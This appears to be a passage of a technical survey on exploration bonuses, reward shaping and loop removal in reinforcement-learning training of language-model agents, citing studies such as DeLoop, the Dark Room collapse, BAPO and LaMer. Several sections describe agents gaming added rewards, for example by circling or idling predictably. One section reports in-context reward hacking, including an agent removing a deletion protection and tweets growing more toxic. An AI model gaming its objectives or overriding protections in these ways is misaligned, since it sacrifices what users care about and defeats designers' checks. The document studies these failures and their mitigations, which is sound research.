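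Standardised credits also keep influencing training after the agent has mastered a task. When all eight attempts succeed, the task advantage is 0, so variety provides the only signal from comparing whole attempts. This is desirable if the aim is a range of solutions. If exploration is only a means to higher success, it would be better to reduce the variety weight over time, as 3SPO does with its novelty reward.

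### Training out repeats without a reward

A designer may not need a reward to remove repeated actions, because they are easy to find in a log. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and the same result. They studied Qwen3 agents on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. When the history exceeds 4,096 tokens, the model replaces older steps with a summary.

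Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. The loops are partly caused by missing records of earlier calls. When Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the latest call from the prompt, the model made the same call again in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. But in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its prompt word for word. When a program blocked repeated calls, the model still proposed them in 71.3% of tasks.

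DeLoop turns the agent's own loops into training examples:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks, and a program marks every step that repeats an earlier call and result.
2. For each marked step, the program finds the first later action in the same run that differs from it and is not itself a repeat.
3. The program pairs the two actions with the history before the repeat. The repeated action becomes the rejected answer $y^-$ and the later one the preferred answer $y^+$.
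4. Training on 8,000 such pairs makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one.

In one run, the agent had to count groups of connected servers on a grid. Its search for an unvisited server kept returning the same one until it marked that server as visited. Pairing the repeated search with the marking step teaches the model to mark the server instead of searching again.

The training method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises

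$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the history, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of $y^+$ more than that of $y^-$, both relative to the original model. The loss contains no task reward, and the pairs can come from failed runs.

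Chen and colleagues compared this with other ways of using the same loops:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Tasks with a loop | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Imitation of the preferred actions only | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| Penalty for repeats, with GRPO | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% |

Removing exact repeats therefore doesn't require a numerical reward. Some signal about what to avoid seems important, though, because imitating good actions without seeing the bad ones worked much less well. In DeLoop, the rule that marks repeats provides that signal.

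Removing the loops did not make the 8B model noticeably better at the tasks. Before training, it failed in 85% of runs with a loop and 68% of runs without one. If the loops had caused that whole difference, eliminating nearly all of them would have raised success to about 31%. Success reached only 25.9%, so a loop in this model is probably more often a sign that a run is going badly than the reason it does. Larger models benefited more, with success rising from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B, perhaps because they made better use of the steps they saved.

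This may also explain why penalising repeats raised success so much in ALFWorld but not at all in CodeGym. The ALFWorld agent was trained on task reward at the same time, so it could learn what to do instead of repeating itself. Chen and colleagues' GRPO run in CodeGym apparently used only the penalty.

DeLoop shortens an agent's runs but doesn't teach it to explore more. The trained 8B model took 4.7 steps per task, down from 15.0. The published averages imply that the untrained model took about 9 steps even in runs without loops, so the improvement goes beyond skipping repeats. In a bandit with varying payoffs, DeLoop would have almost nothing to learn from, because an agent that presses red 40 times receives a slightly different number each time and so never loops by Chen and colleagues' definition. The method also can't help an agent that never escapes its loop, because the run contains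 no later action to prefer. To counter greedy collapse, the model still needs a signal that trying yellow is worthwhile, from a bonus, the task reward or an expert's example.

### Matching the design to the symptom

| Design | Symptom | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for each untried action | The agent stops trying options from a fixed list | Needs a list of actions | Higher coverage and lower regret, but only in small models on bandits |
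| Penalty for repeated observations | Loops and impossible actions in long tasks | Needs observations that repeat exactly, and a well-chosen size | Strongest for success and repetition together; one small model, one run per setting |
| Diverse actions and transitions (DPEPO) | Parallel attempts duplicate each other | Several copies of the environment, demonstrations and about twice GiGPO's tokens | At most 2.2 points over the same training without it |
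| Fading novelty reward (3SPO) | Steps lead back to states already seen in the run | Repeated trials from the same state, and a record of visits | Removal costs about 7 points, partly for other reasons; no measurement of repetition |
| Credit for different trajectories | The agent always takes the same route | Someone must define the differences that count; some loss of success | Variety rises as specified; benefits under disruption on 15 tasks |
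| Preference pairs from loops (DeLoop) | Exact repeats, especially after summarising the history | Thousands of examples in which the agent escaped a loop | Far fewer loops in three model sizes; higher success only in the larger two |

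## Keeping the added reward from displacing the task

An added reward can itself cause repetitive behaviour. If an agent can collect a bonus repeatedly until it finishes the task, training may teach it to delay finishing or to abandon the task.

### Earning more by going in circles

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. A cyclist loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for the final move to the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move between positions towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back.

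Riding straight to the goal from the first position earns a total of 106 points. Riding back and forth earns the same amount in 212 moves and keeps earning after that, so without a step limit the best policy is never to arrive. With a limit of 50 moves, the best policy is to ride back and forth for 46 moves and then finish, which earns 129 points. Because this agent still reaches the goal, its success rate alone would not reveal the problem.

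Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. According to Klassen, the cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids such loops. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. The added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

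$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each state between the first and the last adds its potential when the agent enters and subtracts the same amount when it leaves, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain in the sum. If the last state's potential is zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot change where it starts, so the added reward shifts every policy's total by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

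In the cycling example, the four positions could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal could also have a potential of 9. There is no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$.

| Route | Original reward | +3 for each move forward | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and back once | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Back and forth for 500 moves | −500 | +250 | −500 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

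Under the potential-based reward, the cyclist still gains 3 points for each move forward, but loses them when turning round. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) express the same idea as the rule that, without discounting, the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero.

The potential of 9 at the goal does no harm here because every completed run ends there. Subtracting 9 from all five potentials would make it zero without changing the rewards. But many agents' runs can end in several ways, such as success, a step limit or the agent's decision to stop. An agent that runs out of steps with a potential of 0.9 must lose 0.9 on its last step. Otherwise, it keeps a reward for work it did not finish.

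Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's estimate of progress as the potential. They prove that the best policy stays the same however wrong the estimates are, and they check this on a problem with three states. But their proof assumes that runs never stop. In one of their checks, every state has a potential of 1, and the best total falls from 0.90 to 0.71. If the final state had a potential of 0, the best total would have fallen to −0.10. The best policy did not change in that check, but it would with some other potentials. For example, if the final state had a potential of −10 and the others 0, finishing would earn −7.2, while staying at the start forever would earn −1.

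Their published algorithm also fails to cancel the potentials when the subgoal changes, because it scores the next state against the old subgoal even when the agent is about to receive a new one. An agent that completes five subgoals, each taking its score from 0 to 1, would collect about 5 points from shaping instead of at most 1.

A good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still earn from a state. In one of the grid worlds that Klassen describes, the agent loses 1 point per move and goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time, so the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. If the estimate were perfect, the best action would have the highest expected reward at every step, so even an agent that maximized only its next reward would act correctly.

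### Why novelty bonuses fall outside the guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a policy that is worse at the task earn the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Most novelty bonuses are of this other kind because they depend on what the agent has already seen. In the five-button room, the state never changes, so a potential that depends only on the state could not encourage the agent to press yellow.

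A designer could let the potential depend on the history and set it to the number of different observations so far. It then increases by 1 for each new observation and 0 for each repeat, which is the same as a novelty bonus. But at the end of a run, this potential might be 8 for an agent that solved the task quickly and 30 for one that wandered and failed, and an ordinary novelty bonus leaves these points in the run's total. If the last step subtracted them, the bonus would add zero to every run's total. It would then have no effect in GRPO training that gives each action the advantage of the whole attempt.

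Bonuses for particular actions have the same problem. In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) trained a controller to decide when an agent should search, use a tool, check its work, revise or submit. They prove that a bonus for an action such as checking can change the best policy. If an unnecessary check lowers the final score by 0.02 but adds a bonus of 0.05, the agent gets the most reward by checking every time. Yi and Song therefore trained the controller only on task results and used the frequency of checks and revisions only to study its behaviour.

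A reward that the guarantee doesn't cover can still be useful, as successful exploration bonuses show, but the designer has to test that the task still takes priority. Rewards that are covered need testing too, because the theorem establishes only which policy is best, and training may find a different one.

### The Dark Room study

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a study from July 2026, shows how a very small added reward can ruin an agent. Qwen3 models trained with GRPO in ALFWorld and WebShop. At each step, the model predicted features of the next observation, such as the agent's location or the state of a container, and a program checked the prediction. The added reward was

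$$0.1\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}),$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy of the prediction at step $t$, from 0 to 1. Over a run, these rewards add up to at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing a household task.

The guarantee of potential-based shaping does not apply here, although the formula looks like it, because $\Phi$ scores the agent's own predictions. The agent can raise $\Phi$ by choosing actions whose results are easy to predict.

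| Environment and model | Success without the prediction reward | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.7B | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 42.9% | 0.7% |
| ALFWorld, 8B | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| WebShop with 1,000 products, 4B | 60.4% | 1.0% |
| WebShop with 1.18 million products, 4B | 29.2% | 0.5% |

The ALFWorld rates come from 140 games after training, and the WebShop rates average the last six checks during training. A later test on 200 shopping goals confirmed the fall in the smaller shop, with rates of 60.0% versus 0.5%.

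In ALFWorld, the 4B agent's success rate reached 34.4% after 25 updates, began to fall around update 45, and was zero by update 85. In the smaller shop, the agent's success rate never exceeded 9.4%.

The title refers to an old puzzle about agents that try to avoid surprise: why don't they simply stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens? The collapsed ALFWorld agents did something very similar. They predicted every observation correctly, used all 50 steps and completed nothing. Wang compared a collapsed 1.7B agent with a healthy one over 12 games each:

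| Measure | Healthy agent | Collapsed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat the previous action | 21% | 93% |
| Locations visited per game | 4.6 | 1.25 |
| Invalid actions | 17.3% | 0.5% |

A monitor that counted only invalid actions would have preferred the collapsed agent.

### How normalisation magnifies a small reward

Wang traces the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that four attempts at a task all fail and differ only in their added rewards:

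| Added reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −1.34 | −0.015 |
| 0.01 | −0.45 | −0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| 0.03 | 1.34 | 0.015 |

Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would give the same GRPO advantages. Making the added reward smaller does not help when every attempt in the group fails, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. If the first attempt had succeeded and earned 10, however, the three failures would have had advantages of −0.580, −0.577 and −0.575, so the differences between their added rewards would hardly have mattered. The danger is greatest on tasks that the agent always fails, which are also the tasks where designers most want to add a reward.

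The software that Wang used strengthens this effect by normalising over individual steps, not whole attempts. If an agent makes only one wrong prediction in four attempts of 50 steps each, that step gets a reward of −0.1, the next gets +0.1 as accuracy recovers, and the other 198 get zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.01 gives the wrongly predicted step an advantage of −10. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

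Training then makes the actions that led to the surprise less likely. The agent avoids unfamiliar places and succeeds less often, so more groups consist entirely of failures and the prediction reward gains more influence. In one run, the share of all-failure groups rose from 50–60% to 100%.

### Testing the explanation

Wang varied one part of the training at a time. The next table gives the 4B model's success in ALFWorld, averaged over the last six checks during training.

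| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| The same, with a tenth of the reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, without the division | 51.6% |
| Neither the prediction reward nor the division | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, skipping groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Random rewards with the same variance | 23.4% |

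Removing the division prevented the collapse in ALFWorld and in the smaller shop, where success returned to 59.4%. The prediction reward did not improve success in either case. Random rewards did a lot of damage but did not lead to the dark room, because the agent cannot learn to control them.

The differences between algorithms fit this explanation. GiGPO, which also divides by the standard deviation within a group, collapsed to 0%, while PPO and two other algorithms without this step finished between 37.5% and 48.4%. The successful penalty for repeated observations in ALFWorld was also applied with PPO, which may have prevented the same fault.

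The evidence is weaker on where the large advantages come from. Training also deducted 0.1 for each invalid action, and this penalty contributes to the standard deviation. In the run with a tenth of the prediction reward, no step could gain or lose more than 0.01 from its prediction. If just 1% of actions were invalid, the penalty alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.01, as large as the prediction reward could produce. The penalty might therefore have contributed most of the standard deviation in that run. Wang acknowledges that varying the size of the reward cannot separate the two effects, and the training logs did not record how much each contributed. But agents trained with the same penalty and no prediction reward did not collapse, so the prediction reward was necessary for the collapse.

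The explanation is also less complete for WebShop. Agents there receive partial scores, so a group seldom consists of identical failures. Wang suggests that differences in prediction still outweighed differences in score from the start, but did not measure this.

Most of these results, including the fall from 60.4% to 1.0% and the recovery to 59.4%, come from a single training run. The 4B collapse in ALFWorld occurred with both random seeds tested. All eleven runs with a sustained prediction reward and unmodified normalisation collapsed, apart from those in a synthetic environment where the agent was already near chance. The drop of almost 50 points in ALFWorld is much larger than the error of about 9 points in a single check, but smaller differences, such as that between 49.5% and 52.6%, could be luck. All the comparisons use Qwen3 models and the same training software, so the collapse may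 be faster or slower with other models or software.

Removing the division that caused the collapse did not help an agent that had already collapsed. Wang trained one for 50 more updates without the division, and the agent failed every game in all 11 checks. Because it never succeeded, training had no successes to reinforce. Slowly reducing the prediction reward to zero also failed, but removing it before success began to decline left the agent with a 40.1% success rate.

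### The same signal as an auxiliary loss

A designer can also use the observations without turning them into a reward. Wang trained the model to write the correct description of the next observation, using an imitation loss alongside GRPO. This loss updates the weights directly, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards doesn't magnify it.

In ALFWorld, the 4B model reached 68.6%, 57.9% and 52.1% across three seeds, compared with 42.9%, 40.7% and 48.6% without the loss. In the smaller shop, it reached 71.4% with one seed and 50.5% with another, where the original result was 60.4%.

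The gain in ALFWorld did not come from learning to predict. With the first seed, descriptions shuffled between steps raised success to 81.4%, and random words in the same format raised it to 87.1%. Wang concludes that the extra updates themselves stabilise training. Neither random changes to the weights nor extra training on the task reward had this benefit.

With the auxiliary loss, two of the three seeds for the 8B model fell to zero success, while the third reached 85.0%. Halving the weight of the loss prevented the collapse in one of the two failed seeds. Moving a signal from the reward to the loss avoids the problem with normalisation, but training can still collapse in other ways.

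### Rewarding "I don't know"

An added reward can also make an agent give up too easily. Search agents trained only to answer correctly rarely report that they have not found an answer. Liu, Yin and colleagues (*BAPO*, 2026) tried to correct this by rewarding the response "I don't know". Their table compares several versions of the reward on Qwen2.5-3B, with results averaged over four sets of questions. Precision is the share of attempted questions that the agent answered correctly.

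| Reward for "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 53.1% | 30.6% | 62.4% |
| 0.5 only if every attempt in the group is wrong | 35.2% | 37.8% | 56.0% |
| The same, but mostly withheld early in training | 20.4% | 43.3% | 52.0% |
| Full method | 16.8% | 44.8% | 52.8% |

A fixed reward of 0.5 for saying "I don't know" makes giving up worthwhile whenever the expected reward for answering is below 0.5. Ordinary GRPO training brought this model to only 45.1% accuracy, so "I don't know" was the better choice on many questions, and it also requires no searching. An agent that gives up early in training never finds out which questions it could have learned to answer.

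Rewarding "I don't know" only when every attempt is wrong removes the reward from questions that the agent can sometimes answer, but the agent still came to say it too often. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the other attempts in a group all earn zero, a smaller reward for a single "I don't know" would have reinforced it just as strongly.

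The full method therefore changes the conditions for the reward during training. Early on, the agent receives it only while "I don't know" makes up less than 5% of responses. When accuracy stops improving, the agent receives it more freely, but not for questions on which its attempts still give many different answers. Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary GRPO model failed 76.7% of the questions that the 7B model refused, so the 7B model might have been able to answer about a quarter of them.

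### Side effects without any training

An agent can also pursue a score too far while its weights stay fixed. In *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues describe two ways this happens when an agent repeatedly acts and reads the result. In output refinement, the agent keeps rewriting its output to improve the score. In policy refinement, it changes its plan to get past an obstacle. Both become more common with more rounds of feedback.

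*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines in-context reward hacking as a run in which helpfulness rises above its starting level while safety falls below it. For example, an agent that repeatedly rewrites a tweet to attract more attention may make it more toxic each time. Another agent, told to delete a set of tasks that includes a protected one, tries to remove the protection instead of skipping that task. In both cases, the stated objective leaves out something the user cares about, and each round of feedback gives the agent another chance to sacrifice it to that objective.

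LCO is meant to reduce these side effects. The model writes three to five safety rules before it starts, then generates several candidate actions, combines the best ones and rewrites the weak ones. Another model chooses among the resulting actions and stops the agent if none follows the rules.

| Model | Runs with rising toxicity | With LCO | Tool tasks with unsafe behaviour | With LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
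| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 46.2% | 31.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 36.7% | 22.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 42.9% | 21.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0% | 52.6% | 33.1% | 6.3% |

If toxicity rose and fell at random, it would increase in about half the runs, so GPT-3.5's rate of 54.5% is weak evidence by itself. The rates for the other models are clearly higher. All four models are old, and the table does not show how often current agents behave this way. GPT-4o chose the candidate actions in the tool tasks and GPT-4 judged their safety, so some of the improvement may come from these two related models having similar preferences.

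Pan and colleagues warn that larger models and more careful prompts do not solve the problem, since users forget constraints and models do not always follow them. Wan and colleagues, however, found that a prompt putting safety before the task reduced unsafe behaviour from 31.7% to 7.0% in GPT-3.5, but only from 22.2% to 16.2% in GPT-4. Short tests can also miss the problem, because the first attempt is often harmless. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend testing over more rounds of feedback and adding unusual observations, such as unexpected errors.

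### Checks during training

Before training, the designer should calculate how much an agent could earn from the added rewards without completing the task, including by looping until the step limit. During training, these checks can reveal whether the added reward is taking over:

1. Log every reward term separately. A rising total can hide a falling task reward.
2. For each term, also log the standard deviation within groups of attempts, or within whatever set of values the software normalises. This shows which term controls the updates, even if its average is tiny.
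3. Record the share of groups in which every attempt fails.
4. Test the agent regularly on separate tasks, counting only task success. Record its repeat rate and the length of its runs in the same test.
5. Save the model often, because a collapsed agent may not recover.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Added reward rises while task success falls | The agent pursues the added reward instead of the task | Return to an earlier checkpoint; redesign or remove the term |
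| Success is steady, but runs get longer and repeats increase | The agent collects the bonus before finishing | Pay only once per state, or use a potential |
| Most groups fail, and the added term supplies most of the standard deviation | Normalisation magnifies the added term | Stop dividing by the standard deviation |
| One safe response becomes much more common | The response pays more than trying | Withhold its reward until accuracy stops improving |

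Wang tested an automatic warning for the dark room. It triggers once entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95% and runs have reached 95% of the maximum length. In new runs, the rule detected all three collapses 13 to 73 updates in advance and gave one false alarm among the eleven runs that did not collapse. Falling entropy alone was a poor warning because it also occurred in agents that were improving. The thresholds came from only four runs, so another environment would need its own.

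The last check is to train a second agent without the added term, keeping everything else the same, including the normalisation, the number of updates and the seeds. Keeping the normalisation the same matters a great deal. In the final ALFWorld test, the 4B agent trained with the prediction reward and without the division succeeded in 52.9% of games, 5 points fewer than the 57.9% reached by the agent trained without either. Comparing it only with ordinary GRPO, which includes the division and reached 42.9%, would have made the prediction reward appear to add 10 points.

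## Testing whether the gains carry over to new tasks

An agent that tries more buttons after training may have learned to explore, or it may have learned a routine that happens to suit the bandits it trained on. Testers can tell which only by changing the task, so they should change it gradually and see where the gain stops.

### Levels of transfer

| Level | What changes after training | Example of a test |
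|---|---|---|
| New instances | Hidden details, such as which button pays best | Fresh bandits from the training distribution |
| Longer runs or more options | The size of the task | 300 rounds instead of 50, or ten buttons instead of five |
| Different payoff structure | How actions turn into rewards | Payoffs of 0 or 1 instead of decimals, or much more noise |
| Different kind of task | Rules, actions and observations | Training on guessing games, then a bandit |
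| No bonus | The added reward | Removing the bonus from the prompt and from any further training |

The last level can be combined with any of the others. If the bonus affected the agent only through weight updates during training, an ordinary test with fixed weights already runs without it. The test is harder if the agent previously saw the bonus in its prompt, or if training continues on task reward alone, which may gradually undo the new habit.

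Most of the training results so far come from tests on new instances of the training tasks. Schmied and colleagues trained and tested on bandits from one family, with runs of 50 steps, and trained separately for tic-tac-toe, so their results don't show that learning to explore in bandits also improves play at tic-tac-toe. The ALFWorld agents trained with a penalty for repeated observations faced new rooms in the same simulator. DPEPO did test on types of ScienceWorld task that were absent from training, but its diversity rewards added only 1.1 points there.

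### Longer runs and more options

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5 models on five-option bandits of 50 rounds and tested them for 300. The prompt gave the number of trials and the average payoff of each option. They compared three rewards, all with PPO:

- The payoff itself.
- A regret-based reward, $(\mu_a - \mu_{\min})/(\mu^* - \mu_{\min})$, which scores the chosen option $a$ by its true average and so removes the luck in a single payoff. It works only where the designer knows the true averages.
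- A matching reward, which is 1 if the model picks the same option as UCB and 0 otherwise.

A fourth version learned by imitating about 32,000 UCB decisions with the calculations written out. The table gives the 7B model's results on 64 new bandits from the training distribution, where payoffs are decimals that can be negative. A suffix failure here means the agent never picks the best option from round 150 onwards.

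| Agent | Best option chosen | Greedy choices | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| Model before training | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained on payoffs | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained on regret-based reward | 81.1% | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| Trained on matching reward | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| Imitation of UCB | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |

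All four versions kept their advantage in runs six times longer than those in training, and they gained it by exploiting better. The untrained 7B model never abandoned the best option, but it lost reward by spreading its choices too widely. After training, it settled sooner, and in six of 64 runs (9.4%) it settled permanently on the wrong option. UCB did so in three (4.7%). With so few runs, the difference between six and three could be chance, but the rise from zero to six is less likely to be.

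The same regret-based reward that made an indecisive model explore less made the greedy 3B model explore more. Greedy choices fell from 85.9% to 77.7% of the first 50 rounds, suffix failures fell from 12.5% to 1.6% of runs, and the share of rounds spent on the best option rose from 32.7% to 56.9%. Gemma2 2B also started out stuck on a few buttons and tried more after training on task reward. For the 3B model, however, imitation worked much better than any of the three rewards, raising the share of rounds spent on the best option to 80.8%.

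The matching reward produced the highest share of best choices in the 7B model and also the most suffix failures. Chen and colleagues found the likely reason in its reasoning, where 98% of the texts used the formula

$$\text{average} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the model has tried that option. UCB, as they define it, has the logarithm of the total number of rounds in place of $\ln(N+1)$, so an option's bonus grows while it sits unused. In the model's version it stays the same.

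Suppose one button gives a reward of −0.5 on its only press, while another averages 0.9. With $C = 1$, the first button's index under the learned formula is −0.5 + 0.83 = 0.33, and it stays there forever. UCB would press the button again after about 24 rounds. The model did not follow the learned formula strictly and often miscalculated the logarithm, but when it departed from the formula, it chose the greedy option more than 86% of the time.

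Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn this habit from the matching reward. UCB picks the greedy option in 83% of the first 50 rounds, so a model can collect most of the reward by being greedy and ignoring the rest of the rule. A matching reward that gave more weight to UCB's exploratory choices might avoid this, but they did not test one.

The gains also carried over to tasks with ten options. The untrained 7B model stopped improving early in these runs, while the trained versions performed about as steadily as they did with five options. However, even 300 rounds may be too few to show the full extent to which greedy behaviour hurts performance.

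### A different payoff structure

The first evidence at this level came from *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned language models to imitate records of UCB play. According to Chen and colleagues, the benefit extended to other reward distributions within the same class of bandit.

Chen and colleagues tested this more broadly. They trained one set of models on decimal payoffs and another on payoffs of 0 or 1, then tested each set on the other kind. The models generally stayed competitive with the standard algorithms. When the reward was the payoff itself or was based on regret, the models' worst results varied more, while the matching reward transferred more reliably.

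Imitation failed to carry over from payoffs of 0 and 1 to decimal payoffs. The model trained on 0s and 1s had never seen a negative payoff, and it made mistakes when adding negative numbers. The knowing-doing gap, which imitation had apparently closed in training, also returned. In one test with decimal payoffs, the model picked an option other than the one it had just calculated as best in 78% of rounds. Lowering the average payoff by 1 increased this rate to 89%, and raising the average by 1 reduced the rate to 44%. Such a shift doesn't change which option is best, so it would hardly have affected a model that had learned the principle behind UCB.

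Every trained version performed poorly when the true averages lay between 0 and 1 and the noise had a variance of 3 or 5. At that noise level, a single payoff gave little information about which option was best, and the models gave up on options too soon, as they had learned to do on easier bandits. The version trained on plain payoffs did slightly better than the others. The gains did carry over when the averages spread out along with the noise, so that the best option was no harder to identify.

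### Harder versions and related tasks

Agents in longer tasks often get more than one try. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, use this to reward exploration without a bonus. In their method, LaMer, the agent attempts the same task up to three times. After each failure, it writes a reflection, which it reads before trying again. Training credits an action in attempt $n$ with

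$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total reward of a later attempt, $N$ is the number of attempts and $\gamma$ is usually 0.6. A failed attempt can therefore earn credit for what the agent learned from it. This is an example of meta-reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on many tasks in order to learn quickly on a new one.

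Suppose that a quick guess succeeds 30% of the time and teaches the agent nothing. A careful search succeeds only 10% of the time, but if it fails, the next attempt succeeds 80% of the time. The agent has two attempts, and success earns a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.6 if it comes on the second attempt. Guessing twice then has an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.43, while searching first has an expected reward of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.53. Training on single attempts would favour the guess, because its immediate expected reward is 0.3 rather than 0.1.

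Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way and compared it with ordinary GiGPO, using the same number of attempts per update for both. "With notes" means the GiGPO agent could also read its earlier attempts and reflections.

| Environment | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, three attempts | GiGPO with notes, three attempts | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
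| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 47.9% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 60.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 74.0% | 89.1% |

Without notes, the GiGPO agent gained only 2 to 3 points from its second and third attempts. With notes, it gained 6 points in Sokoban and 8 in Minesweeper, but less than 1 in WebShop. LaMer's agent gained 13 to 30 points, but its first attempt was worse in Minesweeper and WebShop, so ordinary training is better for those two tasks if the agent will get only one attempt.

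LaMer's agent explored more widely than GiGPO's. Jiang and colleagues sampled many attempts at each task, grouped the identical ones and measured the entropy of the groups. The untrained model had the highest entropy, followed by LaMer's agent and then GiGPO's. The untrained model rarely succeeded despite this variety, so LaMer's advantage comes from combining variety with the ability to use what an attempt reveals. LaMer's agent did better when its prompt contained only its reflections than when it also contained the raw attempts (80.5% against 74.4% in Minesweeper), which fits the earlier finding that models copy raw attempts from their prompts.

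Both agents did worse when Sokoban had more boxes or Minesweeper had more mines, but LaMer stayed ahead. At the hardest setting, it led by about 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in Minesweeper.

Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld and held out two others, cooling an object and placing two objects.

| ALFWorld tasks | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer | Difference |
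|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained kinds, average | 83.3% | 94.4% | 11.1 |
| Cooling an object | 58.1% | 81.0% | 22.9 |
| Placing two objects | 36.0% | 50.2% | 14.2 |

LaMer's lead was larger on the held-out tasks, although the ordinary agent also had more room to improve there. On one trained task, cleaning an object, its lead was 22.3 points, about the same as on the held-out cooling task. The held-out tasks closely resemble the trained ones. An agent that has learned to heat a mug in a microwave already knows most of the steps for cooling one in a fridge. Jiang and colleagues don't state how many attempts these rates allow, which matters because LaMer's advantage in the other environments came mainly from the second and third attempts.

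They never tested moving an agent from one environment to another, such as from Minesweeper to WebShop. They claim transfer only to harder versions and to fairly similar domains, and describe adaptation to completely new environments as a future possibility.

### A different kind of task

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this level directly in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*. Their method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of tasks in which the agent has to gather information, including twenty questions, Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship, customer service, murder mysteries and a bandit problem. For most tasks, Llama 3.1 8B made 20 varied attempts. Training then taught the model to favour the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns over a randomly chosen worse one. The method therefore rewards efficient success but not exploration itself.

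To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues trained a model on nine groups of tasks and tested it on the tenth. In the bandit task, the agent had 20 button presses and then had to name the best button. Training on the other nine groups raised its success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. This difference is too large to be luck, given the 400 test runs.

With five buttons, as in the published prompt, a program that pressed each one four times and named the button with the best average would be right about 76% of the time. So the trained model had not mastered even this simple routine. The success rate also doesn't show whether the model spread its presses better or drew a better conclusion from the results. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, because a badly formatted answer counted as a failure and several of the training games used the same answer format.

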